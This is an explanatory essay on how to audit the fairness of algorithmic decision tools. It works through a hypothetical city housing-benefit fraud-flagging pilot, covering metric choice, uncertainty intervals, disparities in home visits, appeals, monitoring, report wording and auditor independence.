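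Lenders keep records of this second kind. Their justification memos describe the model, its performance, the alternatives the lender found and why it rejected them, which is most of what an outsider would need to contest a disparity. But the memos go to the regulator in confidential examinations, so when the CFPB stopped looking for disparate impact, the public could not do so in its place.

Unlike confidential examinations, a publication requirement also gives the employers with the worst results the most reason to post nothing, or to decide that their software falls outside the law. A low ratio may invite a lawsuit, while the Comptroller's findings suggest that employers that post nothing have run little risk of being caught. If many employers with poor results withhold them, the published ratios will make hiring tools look fairer than they are.

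## How should an auditor report a metric result?

New York's law requires an auditor to report little more than a table of ratios. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (Lam, Davidovic and colleagues, 2024) points out that AI auditing has no agreed procedures for doing more. Public bodies have started to write some. TNO's *Fair profiling with algorithms?* (2026) introduces a guideline for government profiling algorithms from the Dutch standards body NEN, and the Swiss Federal Audit Office has a modular guide that auditors can adapt to the risks of each system.

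A full audit could follow eight steps:

| Step | Finding that should stop the audit |
|---|---|
| 1. Ask whether the decision is legitimate and what it replaces | The organisation has no legal basis for the decision, or can't say what happens to people the tool flags |
| 2. Check the target and the tool's validity | The tool predicts something other than what the organisation claims, or does no better than chance |
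| 3. Choose groups and metrics from the harms at stake | The organisation will choose a metric only after seeing the results |
| 4. Measure, with uncertainty | An error rate or a gap is clearly above the agreed limit |
| 5. Examine how staff use the output | Nobody records what staff do with a flag |
| 6. Test notice, explanation and appeal | People can't discover a wrong decision or get anyone to reverse it |
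| 7. Plan how to monitor outcomes after deployment | The organisation won't collect the data it would need to notice a change |
| 8. State a bounded conclusion | The organisation insists on wording that goes beyond the evidence |

Stopping means reporting the problem and withholding any favourable opinion until the organisation has dealt with it. Measurement comes fourth because, as Fleisher argued, whether a gap is evidence of unfairness depends on what the evaluator already knows about the decision. This order also saves money, since reading a statute costs much less than checking thousands of case files.

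Suppose a city is running a six-month pilot of a tool that flags housing-benefit claims for fraud investigation. About one claimant in eleven belongs to a minority, group B, and the rest belong to group A. The city asks an auditor whether the tool is fair.

### Before measuring any gap

The auditor starts with the law, because a system can be unlawful whatever its error rates. In 2020 a Dutch court struck down the legislation behind SyRI, a system for detecting welfare fraud, because it breached the right to privacy. Equal error rates would not have resolved the court's objection. *Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment* (van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2021) explains that the ruling is confined to the circumstances of that case, so it doesn't rule out automated fraud detection in general.

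In the example, a statute lets the city check claims. A flag can lead to a phone call, a request for documents or a home visit. A council of claimants objects to scoring everyone, and the auditor records the objection and the name of the official who overruled it.

The auditor also asks what the tool would replace, a question researchers usually skip. In *How is fairness measured in practice?*, Putman, Lewis and Rudoler reviewed 312 articles on the fairness of predictive algorithms. Of these, 275 made comparisons with another algorithm, and only eight made comparisons with human decisions. Caseworkers currently pick out suspicious claims for the city, so the auditor has them screen the pilot's claims as usual, without seeing the tool's flags.

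The auditor next examines the target and the tool's validity. The city trained the tool on past cases in which claimants had to repay money, but some repayments follow honest mistakes, so repayment is a doubtful measure of fraud. The city also normally learns whether a claim was fraudulent only if it investigates. To address both problems, the auditor draws a random sample of 2,300 claims and has experienced reviewers check every one for fraud, whether or not the tool flagged it.

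The reviewers find fraud in 100 claims and none in the other 2,200. The tool had flagged 242 claims, including 60 of the fraudulent ones. Picking 242 claims at random would have caught about 10, so the tool does detect fraud. The caseworkers had flagged 190 claims and caught 50. (The reviewers will have missed some well-hidden fraud, so "innocent" here means only that they found none.)

If the tool had caught 12 frauds instead of 60, it would barely have beaten random selection. That would be reason enough not to use it, so the auditor could have stopped without checking whether its errors were spread evenly across groups.

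### Who chooses the metric?

An auditor can deal with two problems by making a dated record of the main metric, the groups and the acceptable gap before looking at the results by group. The first is fairness washing, in which someone who has seen the results picks a flattering metric. Putman and colleagues describe growing concern that software offering dozens of metrics makes this easy. The second is that even an honest auditor who runs many tests is likely to get a false alarm. If a perfectly fair tool undergoes 20 independent tests, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, it will fail at least one of them 64% of the time. The auditor can still report other comparisons, labelled as unplanned.

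The choice of metric should start from the harm. Here the main harm is putting innocent people through an investigation, which suggests using the false positive rate. Claimants should help choose the metric, because they know more than auditors about what an investigation is like and which groups have reason to worry.

Their choices may surprise experts. Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2026), in *I think this is fair*, asked people without AI expertise to assess a credit-rating model. Each person chose which characteristics to check, which metric to use for each one, and how much unfairness to accept. Among the 26 people whose answers the researchers analysed in full:

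- Nobody chose demographic parity, the definition behind New York's impact ratio.
- Twenty used different metrics for different characteristics.
- They picked about six characteristics each. Gender, foreign-worker status and age were the most popular, but 15 people also wanted to check whether the model treated people differently depending on whether they had given a telephone number.
- The metric they chose most often was counterfactual fairness, which asks whether a person's result would change if one characteristic changed and everything else stayed the same.

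They were also strict. For several of the most common combinations of characteristic and metric, their average tolerance was between 3% and 6%, whereas experts often allow 10% or 20%. This comparison is rough because a given percentage means different things under different metrics.

The study is a limited guide to public opinion. All but one of the 30 recruits had a degree, 27 were roughly 40 or younger, and none was awaiting a real decision. The researchers also set aside four people who judged the model by the information it used instead of by its results. That was reasonable in a study of outcomes, but an auditor shouldn't set aside such objections. A claimant who thinks the city shouldn't look at her phone records is raising a relevant objection that comparing error rates can't answer.

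When people disagree, the auditor needs a way to decide. Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2025) tried one in *EARN Fairness* with 18 people who had no AI background. A researcher first met each person individually, used interactive software to explain eight metrics, and asked for their top three, the gaps they would accept, and their reasons. Small teams then reviewed the definitions together and negotiated a shared choice.

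A negotiation can leave out the people with the most to lose. A panel of 12 claimants that matched the city's population would have one member from group B, who might easily lose every argument, so the auditor recruits six from each group. The panel members choose the false positive rate as the metric. They require the two groups' rates to be within 2 percentage points of each other and neither to exceed 10%, because equal rates can both be high.

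### What a gap of 3 points means

The auditor now separates the 2,200 innocent claimants by group:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Innocent claimants in the sample | 2,000 | 200 |
| Wrongly flagged by the tool | 160 (8%) | 22 (11%) |
| Wrongly flagged by caseworkers | 120 (6%) | 20 (10%) |

The tool's false positive rate is 3 points higher for group B. Another sample would have given a somewhat different gap, and the standard error estimates how much it would typically vary:

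√(0.08 × 0.92 / 2,000 + 0.11 × 0.89 / 200) = 0.023, or 2.3 points

An approximate 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the observed gap, from −1.5 to 7.5 points. If the auditor repeated the study many times, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true gap. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from group B, because it has only 200 people. Reviewing enough claims to add another 2,000 innocent people from group A would reduce the margin of error only from 4.5 points to 4.4.

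Since the interval includes zero, the vendor can correctly say that there is no statistically significant difference between the groups, but this doesn't show that the rates are equal. The interval also includes a gap of 7 points, at which the tool would wrongly flag innocent people in group B almost twice as often. With samples of this size, a real gap of 3 points would reach significance only about a quarter of the time, so the auditor should expect a non-significant result even if the tool does treat group B worse.

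To support a claim of parity, the auditor has to test for it directly. In an equivalence test, the auditor sets a tolerance in advance and checks whether the whole interval falls inside it. *Anterior's Approach to Fairness Evaluation of Automated Prior Authorization System* (2026) describes a company using this method on its own tool, which helps decide whether a health insurer will approve a treatment. In the welfare example, the interval would have to lie between −2 and 2 points. Even if the tool's true rate were 8% in both groups, the auditor would need about 3,900 innocent claimants in each group for an 80% chance of this result.

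In *What Makes a Fairness Gap Actionable?*, Fan and Wang (2026) call a fairness metric "evidence, not a verdict" and suggest four responses to a gap: fix the problem, collect more data, monitor it, or do nothing for now. The choice depends on the size of the gap, the width of its uncertainty interval, the number of people in the smaller group, and the costs of acting and waiting. In their simulations, this approach reduced the average cost of wrong decisions by 19% compared with acting on the gap alone, though the reduction in a real agency would depend on the costs of its mistakes.

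The city should collect more data. If we treat all possible gaps as equally likely before the study, there is about a two-thirds chance that the true gap is more than 2 points in either direction. That chance is too high to ignore, but not high enough to justify telling the public that the tool discriminates.

Group A's rate of 8% has an interval from about 7% to 9%, so the tool meets the 10% limit for that group. Group B's rate of 11% has an interval from about 7% to 15%, so it is unclear whether the tool meets the limit for Group B.

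Uncertainty is even harder to estimate for smaller groups. Suppose the sample includes ten innocent women over 60 from group B, and the tool flagged none of them. The bootstrap, a common way to estimate uncertainty, redraws the sample many times and recalculates the rate each time. Here every redraw would give 0%, which looks like certainty. But if the true rate were 26%, all ten would still go unflagged about one time in 20. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) warns that bootstrap intervals are unreliable for extremely small groups and proposes a different method for them.

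However, no method can extract much information from ten people. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) recommends calling such a group unresolved and, if there is reason to suspect harm, looking at how the process works. The auditor could check whether the tool penalises something common among older women in group B, such as receiving money from relatives abroad.

### Would equal rates be enough?

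Suppose the city achieved perfect parity by lowering group B's rate to 8%. The tool would then wrongly flag 16 people in group B instead of 22. Across both groups, 176 innocent people would still face investigation, down from 182.

The city could also reach parity by levelling down, in this case by wrongly flagging another 60 people in group A. Common corrections can have a similar effect. Tomar (2025), in *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, tested several fairness corrections on American census data. One method, which adjusted thresholds to equalise error rates, lowered accuracy by 13.3 points both overall and for the worst-off subgroup. Part of this loss arose because the method targeted a different measure of accuracy, on which it lost 5.7 points overall and 3.2 for the worst-off subgroup. An auditor who recommends a correction should therefore report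 each group's rate before and after it, as well as the gap.

The comparison with the caseworkers is just as important. The tool wrongly flags more people in both groups than the caseworkers did, yet the vendor could advertise it as fairer because the gap between the groups is 3 points instead of 4. The tool catches 10 more frauds and puts 42 more innocent people under suspicion. The city can't use a metric to decide whether catching those frauds justifies suspecting those people, but the auditor should make sure that the people deciding know both numbers.

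### What happens after a flag

The auditor goes back to the 182 innocent people the tool flagged and finds that investigators visited the homes of 32 of the 160 in group A and 11 of the 22 in group B. Investigators therefore visited 1.6% of all innocent claimants in group A and 5.5% in group B. The groups differ much more in home visits than in flags, and chance would rarely produce so large a difference in how investigators treated flagged people.

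The scores don't explain this, so the auditor reads the investigators' instructions, which call for a home visit if a claimant misses two phone calls during office hours. More people in group B work day shifts and can't answer their phones. The city could fix this by writing to people before visiting them, without changing the tool.

Finding such a cause depends on what staff write down. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) examines a student-grant system in which analysts opened investigations by following operational instructions, based partly on each student's risk category. An auditor can read those instructions and check whether staff follow them. At the Barcelona employment agency in *Applied and Filtered*, staff chose search terms and compiled shortlists without recording their reasons, so nobody could later work out why a particular candidate had missed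 out.

The Barcelona audit also shows why an auditor should ask who never reaches the tool. People aged 55 and over made up 15.6% of the city's workforce but did not appear in the agency's recruitment records. Comparing shortlisting rates among the people in those records could not have revealed this absence.

### Can an innocent person put it right?

The auditor next checks what the 182 people could find out and what they could do. The city's letter said that their claims were "under review" without mentioning a tool or giving a reason. The city suspended payments to 40 of them. Ten appealed, and nine won after an average of seven weeks. The city could truthfully report that 90% of these appeals succeeded, but 31 of the 40 innocent people got nothing from the appeals process, 30 of them because they never appealed.

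Volunteers with straightforward claims could ask the city why it had flagged them, and an auditor could check whether the answers were accurate and specific enough to dispute. Comparing appeals between groups is also worthwhile, since people who struggle with official letters are probably less likely to appeal.

People seem to value appeals for more than correcting errors. *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026) reports an experiment in which people considered hiring systems with different safeguards and error rates. If they wanted appeals only to correct mistakes, they should have valued them more when the system made more mistakes. But as the error rate rose from 10% to 30%, the effect of offering an appeal on their choices changed by only 0.1 percentage points, with an interval of about 2 points either way. The researchers had decided in advance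 to treat any change within 5 points as practically none, so this is a proper test of equivalence. The experiment measured stated choices about hiring, and benefit claimants may think differently.

*Bridging Formal and Perceived Fairness* (Lindermayr, Cerrato and colleagues, 2026) proposes pairing metric audits with structured assessments by the people affected, to capture what formal metrics miss. The framework is still at an early stage. People may approve of a bad process because staff are polite, or object to a good one because they misunderstand it, so an auditor should report what people think of the process separately from whether they can actually get a wrong decision reversed.

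### Keeping watch

A result from one period can mislead people about the next. In Barcelona, the gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates narrowed from 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022. An auditor who examined only 2017 would have given the agency very different advice from one who examined only 2022.

Before the city extends its pilot, the auditor asks it to decide what it will monitor, how often, and what result would make it suspend the tool. The city should keep sending reviewers a random sample of unflagged claims, because otherwise it will again know the truth only about the people it investigates. It should also track what happens to innocent people after they are investigated, including whether they fall into debt or stop claiming money they are entitled to.

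Monitoring won't settle the question of parity quickly. At the pilot's pace, reviewers would need almost ten years to examine 3,900 innocent claimants from group B. The city could speed this up by reviewing a larger share of group B's claims, provided the reviews use documents it already holds and don't further burden the claimants. If there aren't enough claims, it will have to rely more on evidence about how the process works.

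### Writing the conclusion

A poor conclusion would be:

> The system is fair. We found no significant difference between groups.

A better one would be:

> We examined a random sample of 2,300 housing-benefit claims from the pilot of January to June 2026. Where reviewers found no fraud, the tool had wrongly flagged 160 of 2,000 claimants in group A (8%) and 22 of 200 in group B (11%). The gap is 3 percentage points, with an approximate 95% interval from −1.5 to 7.5. The city's limit, agreed with claimants before we saw the results, is 2 points, and we cannot say whether the tool meets it. Investigators visited the homes of 1.6% of innocent claimants in group A and 5.5% in group B. Without the tool, caseworkers wrongly flagged fewer people in both groups but found less fraud. Most innocent people who lost payments did not appeal. We did not examine disability, the vendor's source code or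 the long-term effects of an investigation. We give no opinion on whether the city should score every claimant.

The longer version gives a critic something to check and a councillor something to act on. It's also harder to quote in an advertisement.

Lam and colleagues would add a formal opinion, a statement about the auditor's independence, and the level of assurance, meaning how thoroughly the auditor checked. They take these ideas from financial auditing, which has four standard opinions. AI auditing has no widely accepted equivalent, so readers can't be sure what a "pass" means. One of the four opinions is the disclaimer, in which the auditor withholds an opinion and explains why. In the example, a disclaimer on parity would suit the evidence, but it shouldn't cover the home visits, where the auditor found a clear problem.

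Tomar argues that a published rate also needs a baseline. In a simulated audit, the choice of best correction changed 37% of the time when some demographic labels were missing. That figure is less alarming beside the 54% of the time that the choice changed when the audit was rerun with complete labels and a different random seed, which also changed the sampled data. An auditor who recommends one version of a tool over another should therefore say how often a rerun would produce the same recommendation.

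### Is this too much to ask?

Reviewing 2,300 claims by hand, at an hour each, would take one person more than a year. But not every tool needs the full procedure. Like the lenders Black and colleagues interviewed, a city could sort its tools by risk, then do a full audit of a tool that triggers home visits and a short one of a tool that sorts incoming mail.

Some of the most useful steps take little time or extra data. Nine of the 26 people in the credit-rating study found that understanding the metrics took considerable time and effort, but a whole session lasted less than two hours. Writing down the metric in advance takes almost no effort. Tomar proposes nine items that every audit report should disclose, such as how the tool performs for combinations of race and sex, and none requires demographic data that the organisation doesn't already have.

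Auditors often find access harder to get than funding. In Barcelona, the company that supplied the search software didn't tell even the agency using it how the software ranked candidates or share the results of any fairness tests. *Access Denied* (2025) calls parity metrics the first and least invasive step in assessing an algorithm, and argues that auditors also need records of the decisions and assumptions behind it. A public body has the most power to demand these records before it signs a contract. If the vendor still refuses, the auditor should report the refusal as a finding, because the agency can't properly supervise a tool it isn't able to examine.

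Demographic data may also be missing. In Barcelona, 24% of records lacked the person's gender. Auditors can estimate group membership from other information. *Algorithmic Gender Prediction Is Illegitimate, But Gender Imputation Can Yield Valid Measurements* (2026) defends such estimates for measuring groups but rejects them for labelling individuals. When the Dutch student-grant agency lacked data on students' migration backgrounds, it asked the national statistics office for aggregate figures, so the auditors didn't need to know any individual student's background.

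But estimating group membership can hide a real gap. Suppose the city has to guess who belongs to each group, and puts 10% of group A's innocent claimants into group B and 20% of group B's into group A. If these mistakes are unrelated to who gets a flag, the measured rates become 8.1% and 9.3%, and the gap shrinks from 3 points to about 1.3. An auditor who knows the error rates of the estimates can correct for this, but the interval will be wider. Tomar's simulations don't remove the problem, because they withheld labels only from the corrections and used complete labels to measure the gaps.

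### Who pays the auditor?

*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) grades auditors by who controls them. The lowest grade goes to an organisation that reviews itself, and the highest to an auditor who has enforceable rights of access and is appointed and paid by someone other than that organisation. Most outside audits of algorithms fall in between, because the organisation being audited pays for them.

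This arrangement lets a client look for the most lenient auditor, a practice known in finance as opinion shopping. Lam and colleagues warn that little prevents it in AI auditing, and that a firm with strict independence standards may lose business. They all work for a company that sells bias audits, so they have an interest in audits becoming common, but this warning is unlikely to promote the industry.

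Their own method has a related weakness because it lets the client run the tests and submit documents for the auditor to verify. They argue that auditors can judge tests more impartially when someone else has performed them. But an auditor who relied on the city's documents would have learned about the home visits only if the city had thought to count them.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends safeguards for audits of leading AI companies, including public registers of conflicts of interest, waiting periods before staff move between auditor and client, and limits on selling the client other services. These safeguards would also suit welfare agencies. Disclosure matters even when nobody has behaved badly. *Applied and Filtered* states that funding restricted the Barcelona audit to bias and fairness, so readers know that nobody assessed the privacy risks it had identified.

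Auditors who use AI face a newer kind of dependence, because their AI may miss the same faults as the checks already in place. Suppose the city's checks miss 10% of faults and an AI auditor also misses 10%. If their mistakes are unrelated, only 1% of faults will get past both. But if both rely on the same underlying model and always miss the same faults, 10% will still get past both.

### Does an auditor have the authority to judge legitimacy?

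The questions in the first step are mostly factual: which law permits the screening of welfare claimants, who approved it, what they knew about the alternatives, and whether they answered the claimants' objections. A city official could object that elected politicians decide whether to screen claimants, and that nobody elected the auditor. This is a good objection to an auditor who rejects a lawful policy out of personal dislike, but it has less force against these questions. Only a court or the city council can abolish the system, but an auditor who finds no legal basis for it can still refuse a favourable opinion.

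If the report covered only error rates and left out legitimacy, the auditor would not be neutral, because the city could cite the report as approval of the whole scheme, and the claimants' objection to scoring would seem settled. The auditor can make the report harder to cite this way by writing, "we give no opinion on whether the city should score every claimant." Some readers will skip that sentence, but the auditor can make it harder to miss by putting it on the first page, next to the claimants' objection and the name of the official who has to answer it.
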